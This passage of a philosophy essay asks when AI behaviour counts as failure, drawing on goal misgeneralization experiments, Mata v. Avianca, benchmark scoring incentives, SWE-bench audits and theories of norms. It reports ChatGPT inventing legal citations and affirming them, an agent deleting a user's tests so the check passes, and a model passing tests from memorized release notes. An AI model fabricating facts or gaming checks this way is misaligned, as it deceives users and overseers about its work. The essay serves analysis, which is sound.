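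The agents responded to more than just direction. They missed the coin slightly less often than the researchers calculated for a policy that ignored it. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, suggests that a small advantage like this may arise only because an agent has learned to avoid monsters and lava.

Agents became much better at going for the coin when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2 percent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find it anywhere. In the 2023 study, the agent kept learning on the new levels without any information about rewards there, and the study classes the result as correct generalization to the coin. These results come from small networks in one simple game, so they show that the problem can happen but not how often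 it happens in language models. The fix also depended on knowing which two things to separate, because someone who had never thought of moving the coin would have seen only agents that played well.

### What the coin agents were for

If training counts as selection, we can apply the selected-effects account to the coin agents and ask what training favored them for. The training algorithm samples many actions and strengthens those that lead to more reward than expected. This is at least similar to an animal's learning by trial and error, which some selected-effects theorists count as selection, though it isn't natural selection, since no population of networks competes and breeds. Langosco and colleagues also compare training with evolution, observing that evolution favors genetic fitness but people care more about food and love than about the number of their descendants.

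On one reading, the coin agents were for getting coins, because running to the right earned no reward in itself. If the researchers had removed the coins, training would not have strengthened that habit, just as selection would not have favored a heart that squeezed without moving blood. On this reading, an agent that runs past a coin doesn't do what it is for.

On another reading, the agents' function was to run right. Training can strengthen only tendencies that a network already shows to some degree, and the tests suggest that the agents never developed a tendency to seek coins. They learned to run right instead, and did so almost perfectly on the test levels.

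These readings may be compatible. A heart contracts, which moves blood, which keeps the animal alive, and selection favored it for all three. Likewise, running right led to the coin, which led to reward. It is hard to say how far along such a chain a thing's function lies. Millikan and Neander disagreed about a similar case, a frog that snaps at any small dark moving thing because such things were usually food in its ancestors' ponds. Millikan held that the frog's response is about food, and Neander that it is about small dark moving things.

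Sometimes the training history doesn't settle what an agent was for. In another of the experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, leaving out occasions when it had to pass the red line on the way. Every rewarded object in training had been both yellow and a line, so the training history doesn't show whether the agent was for finding lines or yellow things. The researchers say only that *if* it was meant to collect lines, its choice is a case of misgeneralization. To settle the matter, we would need to know what they intended, but the selected-effects account was supposed to work without appealing to intentions.

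Even if the coin agents were for getting coins, they don't malfunction in Neander's sense when they miss one, because they can still get coins in the conditions of their training. A healthy sperm that arrives second hasn't malfunctioned either, nor has a torch with a flat battery. Restoring such an agent to its original state wouldn't help, because it is still in that state.

As with organs, a standard set by what training selected for doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to act. If raters rewarded a chatbot for flattering them, its training selected for flattery, and a blunt, honest reply fails by that standard.

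### The invented cases in Mata v. Avianca

The best-known dispute over whether an AI system failed concerns *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief with detailed citations to nonexistent cases that OpenAI's ChatGPT had generated. When they asked ChatGPT to verify the cases, it responded that they were real. Sarma (2026) argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that ChatGPT "functioned exactly as designed" because it produced the text most likely to score highly under its reward model, which favored helpful, confident and well-formatted answers. On this view, the lawyers erred by treating ChatGPT as something that could give testimony.

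"As designed" could refer to two of the standards in the table. Sarma describes one of them, the training objective. Those citations might have earned a high reward, though only someone with access to the reward model could check. But that wouldn't mean the developers intended ChatGPT to invent cases. The program that adds when it should multiply also runs exactly as its code requires, yet it fails its specification.

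There is evidence that the developers did not intend it. In a 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, call hallucination (producing confident, plausible falsehoods) "an unintended outcome of training objectives and evaluation incentives". But they wrote this three years after the brief, so it is not a record of what anyone intended at the time. Neither is the Model Spec, which OpenAI first published in 2024.

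Sarma would probably accept much of this. The same paper lists hallucination as a failure mode, under the name "unwarranted continuation", because the system keeps generating text when it has no evidence for what it asserts. The two claims are consistent because they apply different standards. On Sarma's view, the citations met the training objective but violated a norm about evidence. Sarma also argues that no system of this design can be governed by norms at all, but that argument concerns rule-following and doesn't affect whether the citations were wrong.

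The lawyers' request supplies a simpler standard. They asked for real cases and didn't get them. Whether a false answer is a failure can also depend on the request. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong, so each reply also broke the instruction. If they had asked for its best guess, a wrong date would have been unlucky but wouldn't have breached the request.

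### Why training and tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues agree with Sarma that the behavior has a systematic cause, but they attribute it to incentives that developers could change. Part of the behavior arises in the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text. A model can learn to spell because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so it can't work out one it hasn't seen. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text helps estimate how many never appear. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, then a model fresh from this stage should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. This result applies to an idealized setting and assumes that the model's probabilities match the text reasonably well.

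Court citations seem to be facts of this kind, since most decisions attract little discussion. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test that uses made-up concepts, cites several studies in which models fabricated more about concepts that were rarer in their training text. It names law as a field where this is a particular concern.

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever *p* is above 0. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine graded this way. The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading rules might still have favored a fair answer with an invented detail over "I don't know".

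Now suppose a wrong answer costs *L* points. A guess is then worth

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*),

which is above 0 only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). If a mistake costs 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent likely to be right.

OpenAI published figures for two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows show how the same answers score under the two grading schemes.

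| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Points per 100 questions if mistakes are free | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions if a mistake costs 1 point | −4 | −51 |

By the usual standard, o4-mini is slightly better, although it is wrong about three times in four. Any penalty for a wrong answer above about a twenty-fifth of a point reverses the order. By the standard in the last row, a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would score 0 and beat both models, though nobody would want to use it. Setting a penalty means judging how much worse a false answer is than a useless one, and that varies. An invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented load limit for an elevator.

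For this reason Kalai and colleagues want tests to include the scoring rule in each question. In the 2026 article they tried this with the 4,326 SimpleQA questions on four leading models of the time, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple remedy for false answers, in which the model answers twice, compares the two answers, and declines to answer if they are inconsistent. Without a stated rule, the remedy reduced right answers as well as false ones, so a developer who chose models by accuracy would have rejected it. When the question included the rule, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty. All four models scored below zero without the remedy when the penalty for a mistake was 3 or 9 points, even though the penalty was stated in the question. The researchers ran the models on default settings, so the experiment is a poor guide to which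 model is best.

Developers compare versions of a model and keep those that score well. This is closer to natural selection than adjusting a single network is, so a selected-effects theorist can use it to assign functions. If accuracy decides which versions are kept, guessing survives because some guesses are right. A fabricated citation is then like a sperm that never reaches an egg. It doesn't achieve what guesses are kept for, but the mechanism that produced it isn't broken. If raters instead rewarded a confident tone without checking the facts, the fabrication didn't fail even in that way, because it achieved everything that training had selected for. Determining which description fits ChatGPT in 2023 would require records that OpenAI hasn't made public.

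### When the test is wrong

A test is an artifact too, and it can fall short of its own standard. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from open-source projects. The model receives a description of a fault and has to change the code so that it passes a hidden set of tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the problems. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138.

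In 35.5 percent of the 138 problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. In one problem, the task was to make a program that draws diagrams of code take account of type hints, and the tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`. A programmer could fix the fault without creating a function of that name, and the tests would reject the fix. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had repaired three faults. The remaining 5.1 percent had other flaws.

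A model that fails such a test meets the standard in the description but not the one in the code, so reporting that it failed to fix the fault would be a mistake.

The 59.4 percent applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI picked because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and flawed problems are bound to be common among those that a good model keeps failing. It works out at about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full 500. The research organization Epoch AI had earlier estimated that roughly 5 to 10 percent of the full set was invalid, and noted that the figure depends on how strictly one judges. OpenAI's summary is also a little stronger than its detailed account. In the summary, OpenAI attributes the flaws to tests that reject correct solutions, while the detailed account includes faults in the problem descriptions.

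Passing a test can also be misleading. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning included the software version in which that parameter had appeared. Its training data evidently included the release notes. The pass showed that the model had been trained on something close to the answer, but not that it could work the answer out.

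OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks are broken, and OpenAI withdraws its recommendation there. Even experts who are checking whether tests meet the standard of a good test don't agree on which ones do. An automated review with a final human check marked 200 tasks as broken, while human engineers marked 249. They differed most over tests that check too little and so let incomplete repairs pass, which the engineers judged to be the main fault in 9.4 percent of tasks and the automated review in 4.1 percent.

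### Naming the standard first

Before calling something an AI system did a failure, we can go through these steps:

1. Describe the behavior without words such as "error", "cheating" or "hallucination", which already contain a verdict.
2. List the standards that might apply, and find evidence for each that dates from before the event.
3. Check that each standard covers this version of the system and this kind of situation. If none does, the behavior was only unexpected or unwelcome.
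4. If the verdict comes from a test, check that the test accepts good work and rejects bad work.
5. State the verdict together with the standard. If the standards conflict, say which one matters for the decision at hand.

The agent that was supposed to make a program pass its tests deleted them instead. Described neutrally, it removed the test files, and the test command then reported no failures. The user's typed request doesn't clearly settle whether the agent failed, since a program with no tests has neither failed nor passed any. She evidently wanted a working program, and by that standard the agent failed. It also failed by the developer's specification if that forbids deleting a user's files without permission. But if an automatic check in training gave a reward whenever the test command reported no failures, the deletion did well by the training objective, and the check failed by the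 standard for checks.

The user only needs to know whether the agent served her purpose, because she is deciding whether to accept the work. The developer has to decide what to change, so he also needs to know whether the agent passed the check. If he records only that it failed the user, he may reword its instructions and leave in place the reward that encouraged it to delete tests.

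## Whether a system's own goal gives it a norm it can fail

The user whose agent deleted her tests can say that it failed her purpose. It is harder to say whether the agent also failed by the standard of a goal of its own. A chess program that plays legally and loses seems to fall short of something, even if nobody cares whether it wins. If it does, having a goal is enough to subject a system to the norm of taking the means to that goal. Philosophers call this the instrumental principle and usually discuss it as a rule for people.

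### Why a norm must allow for error

A goal can supply a norm only if something other than the act we are judging determines what the goal is. A norm has to rule something out, and it couldn't if we inferred a system's goal from whatever the system did. If a chess program lost its queen, for example, we would conclude that it was trying to lose its queen. No move could then be a mistake, and the program could never violate the instrumental principle.

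*Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* illustrates the problem with a king from Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who commands only what would happen anyway. Nobody disobeys him, but his orders don't regulate anything. Critics make the same complaint about the view, associated with Hume, that all of people's reasons for acting come from their desires.

Korsgaard (1997) argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that if a person's end is whatever he wants most, and his actions show what he wants most, then nobody could violate the instrumental principle, so it couldn't guide anyone. In one of her examples, a man in his thirties needs a course of injections now to live past fifty, but he refuses because he has a horror of needles. On this view, his end was to avoid needles, and he has taken the means to it, even though he seems to be failing to take the means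 to a long life. Korsgaard concludes that to have an end, a person must commit herself to it, and that she can't be required to take the means unless some ends are themselves required.

The last part of this conclusion seems too strong. Suppose a woman intends to catch the 8:10 train and knows she has to leave by 8:00. At 8:00 she still intends to catch it, but she goes on reading. Something has gone wrong, although nothing required her to catch that train. For this to be true, her intention only has to be a fact about her that doesn't depend on whether she leaves.

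Korsgaard could ask why the woman shouldn't just give up the train. Perhaps the woman may do so. In his half of *Normativity and Judgement* (Papineau and Tanney 1999), David Papineau credits Broome with showing that "you ought to leave" doesn't follow from "you want to catch the train" and "you must leave to catch it". The "ought" applies only to the whole conditional "if you want to catch the train, you leave". Similarly, if John is married then he must have a wife, but it doesn't follow that he couldn't have stayed single. On this reading, the woman can satisfy the norm by leaving or by dropping her plan, and she violates it only by keeping the plan and staying put.

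This means a system can err even if no particular goal is required of it, but it also makes errors harder to detect. If a system's goal changes halfway through a task, the system may satisfy the norm throughout without ever reaching its original goal.

Some philosophers doubt that the instrumental principle is a norm at all. *Against All Reason* holds that it must be reasonable to expect agents to meet a norm, and possible for them to violate it. The paper argues that some versions of the instrumental principle pass one of these tests and some pass the other, but none passes both. According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz argued in 2005 that instrumental rationality was a myth, but his objections turned out to apply to coherence requirements in general.

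### How strong the requirement is

*Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error* (Lavin 2004) examines the requirement that error be possible, which could mean that some conceivable act would break the norm or, more strongly, that the subject itself must be able to break it. Suppose a chess program picks its moves from a list of legal ones, so it can't move a rook diagonally. On the weaker reading, the program can still be subject to the rule for rooks, because a diagonal move would break it. On the stronger reading, the program would be subject to the rule only if somebody introduced a fault. Kant discussed a similar case, a perfectly good will that cannot act wrongly. He thought the moral law applied to such a will but didn't command it to do anything.

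Lavin argues that the stronger reading is incompatible with constitutivism, the view that the norms of action follow from what it is to act. Korsgaard holds a view of this kind. If taking the means to one's end is part of what acting is, then a creature that fails to take them isn't acting, so it can't be acting badly.

A constitutivist can reply that acting requires only a tendency to take the means, and a tendency can have exceptions. *Instrumental Rationality* mentions this version of the view. *The Error Condition* (2019) argues instead that earlier interpretations of the requirement implicitly treat error as a perfection of an action. On its account, error is an imperfection that we can explain by the capacities involved. For example, someone who can add and gets a sum wrong is still using her ability to add, but badly.

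The weaker reading seems to be enough for standards that apply to things. A clock so well made that it could never run slow would still meet the standard for clocks. On that reading, a system's goal would have to rule out some possible behavior, but the system wouldn't have to be capable of it.

### Kripke's machine

Saul Kripke argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that a system's physical makeup isn't enough to establish what its goal is. The makeup does settle what the system would do in all sorts of conditions, including many that never arise, so we can learn more from it than from any single act.

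Kripke argued that we can't tell from a machine's dispositions alone whether it has broken down. A real adding machine isn't disposed to give the sum of any two numbers, because it is finite and has no answer when the numbers are too large. More seriously, its gears can slip and its wires can melt, and in those conditions it is physically disposed to give other answers. To say that it has broken down, we have to know which of its dispositions belong to the program it is supposed to carry out. Kripke thought this depended on the designer. If an eccentric designer wanted the gears to slip at that point, the machine would be working perfectly.

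Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees, but its sensor reads two degrees too high, so it keeps the room at 18. It is failing if its goal is a room at 20 degrees, but succeeding if its goal is a sensor reading of 20. An engineer could describe every wire in the thermostat and predict everything it will do without finding out which goal it has. We say it is failing because we know that people make thermostats to control the temperature of rooms.

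Looking for a disposition to correct mistakes might help. If a navigation program recalculates the route whenever the driver leaves it, its behavior seems to show which positions count as departures. But the part that detects departures can also go wrong. If it stops responding to departures of less than a mile, we have to ask whether it has broken down or whether small departures never counted, which is Kripke's question again.

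Papineau makes a similar point about judgment. A person's disposition to call certain things green doesn't make her right, because she, or even her whole community, may be systematically prone to error. He concludes that we shouldn't try to derive an "ought" from dispositions, but he thinks we can still use causal or historical terms to explain what a judgment is about.

Kripke's argument shows that a system's present dispositions don't settle what counts as a breakdown. A history of selection might still settle it, as it may for a heart, and so might a designer's intention. But then the system's goal depends on where the system came from. The agents that ran past the coin show how hard it can be to say what such a history selected for.

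### Ten runs on a grid

Suppose an agent moves one square at a time through a grid with walls and has to reach an exit within 12 moves. One route takes 6 moves and another takes 10. In ten runs, the agent takes the shorter route seven times and the longer one three times.

At least two goals fit this record:

| | Goal A: reach the exit in as few moves as possible | Goal B: reach the exit within 12 moves |
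|---|---|---|
| Seven short runs | Correct | Correct |
| Three long runs | Errors, by 4 moves each | Correct |

Goal B requires no errors, but whether it fits better than goal A depends on how often an agent with goal A would make mistakes. An agent with goal B has no reason to prefer either route. If it chose by tossing a coin, the chance of getting exactly this sequence of runs would be (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If the agent has goal A and makes a mistake in 30 percent of runs, the chance is 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 1 in 450, so goal A fits about twice as well. If it makes a mistake in only 10 percent of runs, the chance is 0.9⁷ × 0.1³, or about 1 in 2,100, and goal B fits about twice as well. To infer the goal, we therefore need to know the agent's error rate, but we can't count its mistakes until we know its goal.

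More runs on the same grid wouldn't solve this. An agent with goal B and a habit of taking the short route 70 percent of the time would behave exactly like an agent with goal A that slips 30 percent of the time.

We can get more evidence about which goal the agent has by changing the grid. If we cut the limit from 12 moves to 8, the long route no longer reaches the exit in time. An agent with goal B should then stop taking it, while an agent with goal A that slips at random should still take it in about three runs out of ten. If the detours stop, someone could still say that the agent has goal A but slips less when more depends on it. To test this, we could restore the limit of 12 and lengthen the long route from 10 moves to 12. If worse slips are rarer, an agent with goal A should now make fewer detours, but nothing has changed for an agent with goal B. We could also open a gap in the wall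 that lets the agent return to the short route after leaving it. Only an agent with goal A has a reason to use the gap.

These tests assume that the agent has the same goal on every grid. They also compare only the goals that somebody has thought of. If the long route had a coin on it, the agent might have been trying to reach the coin.

### The useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B a text version of a grid and told it to reach a goal square. In some grids, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to collect a key first. It reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its moves off a shortest route were toward the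 key.

Another grid had two equally short routes, only one of which went past a key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs. This doesn't count as an error under goal A, since it adds no moves, but it suggests that the key was influencing the agent.

The agent's only goal may have been to reach the goal square, with the key distracting it, or it may also have had the goal of collecting keys. The low rate of 17 percent favors distraction, because an agent that valued keys would presumably have collected more of them when they were so close. But if it valued them only slightly, most of the detours wouldn't have been worth making. One could test these explanations by moving the key further away in small steps and measuring how quickly the rate falls.

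The researchers tested whether the agent's ordinary mistakes came from a preference for a particular direction, like the coin-game agent's. They rotated and reflected the grids, and swapped the start with the goal, without changing the length of the shortest route. These changes made no statistically significant difference to the agent's performance, so it probably had no such preference. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, as we would expect if it had the assigned goal but limited ability.

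Arghal and colleagues note that observers can in principle identify an agent's goal from its behavior if they can design its environments, and if the agent pursues the goal perfectly and generalizes perfectly to new settings. Language-model agents probably don't meet these conditions, so the researchers also examined the model's activations, the numbers its network computes while producing a reply. They trained separate programs, called probes, to predict features of the grid from these numbers. The probes recovered a rough map, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal square, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map.

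A map like this can help explain a detour. If the agent's map wrongly shows a wall across the short route, the long route is the best one on that map. The agent has made a mistake about the grid, but it has taken what seemed to be the means to its goal. Intuitively, this is a different fault from knowing the short route and not taking it.

But a probe might find the positions of both the exit and the key in the map without showing which one the agent is trying to reach. The researchers would also need to change the numbers that encode the exit's position and see whether the agent heads somewhere else. Even then, Kripke could ask which of the resulting dispositions count as the agent working properly. Evidence from inside the model narrows down the goals we can reasonably attribute to it, but it's more evidence of the same general kind.

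### Abilities that a model doesn't use

In the examples so far, it is hard to distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate them. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it by

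goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score).

Suppose a model's task is to build a tall tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 centimeters. The model would average 17 if it fully used its abilities, but it averages 16.5. It gains 1.5 of the 2 centimeters it could gain over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

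The researchers estimated the score a model would get if it fully used its abilities by testing each part of a task separately. In the tower task, the model could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of around 10 percent of the block's height. The researchers recorded the model's errors in a separate test where it only had to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it made errors of the same size in the full task and always chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest.

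There were three other tasks. In one, the model was told every block's height and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In another, it also had to build the towers step by step, while the program sometimes replaced the model's action with a random one or inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of this with the noisy measurements.

Most of the eight models, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of 1 on some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short when they had to gather information, though the researchers couldn't be certain. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued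 without taking more. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed. The researchers ran the tests in March and April 2025, when some of the models were about a year old or older. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

The method has some weak points. Everitt and colleagues assume that a small task requires less goal-directedness than a large one. If it doesn't, a model might hold back on both and appear to lack ability. They also assume that the models understood how to combine the parts. Judging by the logs, the models nearly always did, though on three of the tasks the researchers had to hint to them that their first idea might not be the best.

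On Neander's account, a heart malfunctions when it *can't* do what selection favored. A model that scores low here could have done better and didn't, so it is more like the woman who still intends to catch her train but keeps reading than like a failing heart.

But the woman's intention was her own, while the researchers assigned the goal of building a tall tower. They say they measure goal-directedness only toward the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short and finish tasks promptly, which could conflict with taking many careful measurements. If the model's own goal is a reasonably tall tower in a reasonable number of steps, stopping early may be the right way to achieve it. The shortfall is clearly a failure by the assigned goal, but whether it is also a failure by the model's own goal depends on how much weight that goal gives to brevity,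 if any.

A better test would estimate a value for brevity from one set of tasks and use it to predict where the model stops in another. Choosing a value that makes every stopping point correct would be too easy, and it would repeat the mistake of inferring the goal from the behavior. If a single value predicted most of the results, the exceptions would be good candidates for errors by the standard of the model's own goal. If no value worked, it would be doubtful that the model had a stable goal of this kind. Gemini's remark that it should probably measure again is also inconclusive. It could express a standard the model was failing to meet, or it could just be the sort of sentence people write before taking a shortcut.

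### Taylor's "Is Requires Ought"

Perhaps some goals come with a certain activity, so we don't have to infer them from mistakes and successes. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor argues for something like this in her essay "Is Requires Ought". Her thesis is that every factual claim relies on at least one "ought" claim. In reply to comments, she says more carefully that any reasonable agent that makes factual claims and has its own justification for them also accepts some "ought" claims.

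If you believe there is a plate on your desk because you can see it, someone might ask why you trust your eyes. You might answer that your visual system is there to give you accurate information and is working well. This answer already treats your visual system as having a job it ought to do. Taylor then applies the point to reasoning. If you believe a theorem because you checked the proof, you are using yourself as a tool and relying on that tool to have worked properly. So you have to accept that you ought to read the symbols correctly and follow each step, or give up your claim to have checked the proof.

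If the argument works, a reasoner can fail to meet a standard that doesn't depend on what it actually does. Someone who reads a plus sign as a minus sign while checking a proof has made a mistake, even if she does it every time.

Several readers objected. One pointed out that an automatic theorem prover produces true statements of arithmetic without relying on any "ought". Taylor replied that the prover can't ask where its axioms come from, and that a mathematician who trusts its results has to follow norms when checking that it works. Another reader brought up cats, which seem to have useful maps of the world without worrying about what their eyes are for. The reader suggested that if cats have implicit "oughts", we could ascribe them to rocks too. Taylor answered that her argument concerns reflective reasoners, and cats probably aren't reflective.

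That answer limits her conclusion a good deal. The reader replied that most people have mostly accurate beliefs without considering how they got them. Taylor thinks coherence requires a reasoner to regard its beliefs as coming from a reliable source. But a reasoner could have no beliefs about the source, and then its other beliefs would have nothing to conflict with.

The most important objection concerns the word "ought". In Taylor's sense, an agent believes it ought to do something if it has a kind of set point, like a thermostat's, for making it true that it does it. Her critics said that this might be an interesting claim about set points, but that calling them "oughts" suggests more than she has shown. In her sense, a thermostat comes close to accepting that it ought to heat the room. And even if a reasoner has to *accept* that it ought to check proofs carefully, it doesn't follow that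 it really ought to. One reader suggested that the argument supports only conditional claims, such as "if you want accurate beliefs, you should check your proofs". These claims seem true, but they leave open whether anyone ought to want accurate beliefs.

### Papineau on ends without value

Papineau (2013) would put the objection more strongly. In *There Are No Norms of Belief*, he agrees that people often ought to seek the truth, but only because it has moral, personal or perhaps aesthetic value in those cases. Doctors ought to find out which treatments work because their patients' health matters. Nothing of value depends on the number of blades of grass on his lawn, so he thinks there is nothing wrong with a false belief about it.

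Papineau applies the same reasoning to chess. Suppose you don't care about winning a game, and winning would badly distress your opponent. Moving your queen may still be your best move, because otherwise your opponent will pin it in two moves' time. Papineau denies that you therefore ought to move it, because "best" here means best for winning, and winning has no value in this game.

Saying that a chess program failed when it lost could mean two things. The first is that it fell short of winning and made some moves that were bad by that standard. This is a real failure, and not just a disappointment for the owner, if something independent of those moves fixes winning as the goal. The second is that the program ought to have played better, in a sense that recommends an action. On Papineau's view, the second doesn't follow from the first, because it also requires that winning be worth something.

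Korsgaard would agree that a norm about means needs support from a norm about ends, although she finds that support in the agent's autonomy. Neither she nor Papineau thinks that steering toward an outcome is enough to create a norm. The woman with the train to catch may seem a counterexample, since she goes wrong even if catching it is worthless. Papineau could say that she is only incoherent, and ask why incoherence should matter if nothing of value depends on it.

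### Burge's natural norms

Tyler Burge defends a less demanding idea of a norm in "Primitive Agency and Natural Norms" (2009). He thinks agency begins long before reasoning, with very simple organisms. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface in coordination. Burge counts this as something the whole organism does, unlike the chemical reactions inside it. Because such activities serve functions in the organism's life, it can perform them well or badly. Burge calls the resulting standards natural norms. They apply even though the paramecium can't understand them and nobody set them.

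Papineau doesn't object to talk of biological norms on the deflationary reading, which doesn't treat them as prescriptions. Burge can accept this reading, because his natural norms are standards for how well an animal does something, and a paramecium can fall short of one without being guided by it. So the two philosophers disagree more about how much "norm" should mean than about paramecia.

It is less clear whether Burge's idea extends to AI systems. A paramecium has needs that don't depend on how it happens to swim, so we can say it has gone the wrong way when it swims into water that will kill it. The grid-world agent has no such needs, and a language-model agent doesn't die if its tower is too short. An instruction, a designer's purpose or a history of training would have to set the norm for these systems, as an animal's needs do for Burge. If one of these establishes that the grid-world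 agent's goal is to reach the exit in as few moves as possible, its three detours are errors. Papineau could accept that and still say the errors don't matter unless somebody has a reason to want the agent there sooner.

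## Whether a standard for a thing requires someone to act

Sellars claims that ought-to-be's imply ought-to-do's. As Chrisman spells this out, when things of some kind ought to be in a certain state, "one ought to bring it about" that they are, "where possible" and other things being equal. If Sellars is right, and the grid-world agent ought to take the shorter route, then somebody ought to do something about its detours.

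Chrisman thinks a standard for a thing implies that someone has a duty to see it met, and that this inference depends on the meanings of the words rather than on logical form. Sellars thought many good inferences work this way. For example, "Pittsburgh is to the west of Princeton" implies "Princeton is to the east of Pittsburgh", but only someone who knows what "west" and "east" mean can see why. We can test Chrisman's claim by looking for a standard that clearly holds although nobody has a duty to see it met.

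### How learners meet standards they don't understand

Sellars needed the link to explain how children learn to talk. The puzzle about learning the word "red" becomes a regress when applied to a whole language. To obey the rules of English, a girl would need a language in which to understand them. To obey the rules of that language she would need another, and so on, so she could never start.

If the girl calls a cat "dog", she has made a mistake. Saying that she only picks up habits doesn't explain why, because a mere habit of calling cats "dog" would be neither right nor wrong.

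Sellars used the term "pattern-governed behavior" for something between obeying a rule and having a habit. Such behavior fits a pattern because something has strengthened the tendency to fit it and weakened the tendency to depart from it, not because anyone produces the behavior with that intention. When a girl says "dog" to a dog, her father smiles and says it back. When she says it to a cat, he says "No, cat." After some months she mostly gets it right, without ever intending to follow a rule about dogs.

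Her father does have the rule in mind, like the master who trains his dog to come. His ought-to-do explains why the girl meets the ought-to-be, and she can meet it without already knowing a language.

The patterns include much more than naming things. Sellars lists responses to objects, such as saying "this is red" in front of a tomato; moves from one sentence to another, such as "lightning, so shortly thunder"; and steps from words to action, such as saying "I will now raise my hand" and then raising it. He thought the combinations that speakers avoid were by far the more important part. A child who seriously said that it was raining and not raining would not yet be saying anything about the weather.

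Giromini (2023), in *Deberes de ser*, calls this a division of labor, in which the girl's utterance is correct or incorrect and the father receives the praise or blame. One person can also have both roles. A man who ought to feel sympathy for mourners, but doesn't, can work on his own reactions, so the standard applies to him and he is also the person who ought to see that he meets it.

### Who trained the first trainers

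This stops the regress of languages but seems to start a regress of trainers. The father can correct his daughter only because he learned to talk from his own parents, and the first people to speak had nobody to teach them.

Sellars's work can help answer this question. With his example of the bees, he already allowed for patterns that arise without a trainer. He also denied that children learn a language in layers, first talk about things and then talk about talk. He thought they fumble toward both at once and pick up bits of each together.

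If the species learned in a similar way, there need not have been a first speaker. Every native speaker of French learned it from people who spoke French or something very close to it, yet nobody spoke French two thousand years ago. Similarly, our ancestors may have had alarm calls that natural selection shaped, and adults may have cuffed a youngster who gave the leopard call for an eagle, without thinking about what the youngster ought to do. Over many generations, some of their descendants could have begun to have such thoughts. This is a guess about prehistory, and it shows only that the regress of trainers can end.

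But the answer creates a difficulty for the implication. At the start of this story, the calls fit a pattern, but nobody was obeying a rule. If a leopard call given for an eagle was already wrong, there was a standard before there was anyone with a duty. If it was only unusual, no call could be wrong until somebody could think of it as wrong. Sellars's view of rules suggests that the call was only unusual. Ruth Millikan, who studied under him, held that it was already wrong.

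### Conditional, existential and universal

"One ought to bring it about" doesn't tell us who "one" is. Chrisman distinguishes three readings of what "X ought to be φ" implies:

- **Conditional:** if someone is responsible for X's being φ, that person ought to do what he or she can to bring it about.
- **Existential:** someone ought to do what he or she can to bring it about.
- **Universal:** everyone ought to do what he or she can to bring it about.

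Each holds only if other things are equal. The conditional reading doesn't make the duty depend on anyone's wishes. A repairer responsible for a clock ought to fix it whether or not she wants to.

| Standard | Conditional | Existential | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour | Holds | Fails if nobody has charge of the clock | Fails |
| This child ought to be able to tie his shoes by age four | Holds | Holds: his guardians ought to teach him | Fails |
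| People ought to feel outrage about genocide | Holds | Holds | Plausible, with many exceptions |
| The bomb ought to spread shrapnel widely | Holds, by the standards of the job | Fails | Fails |

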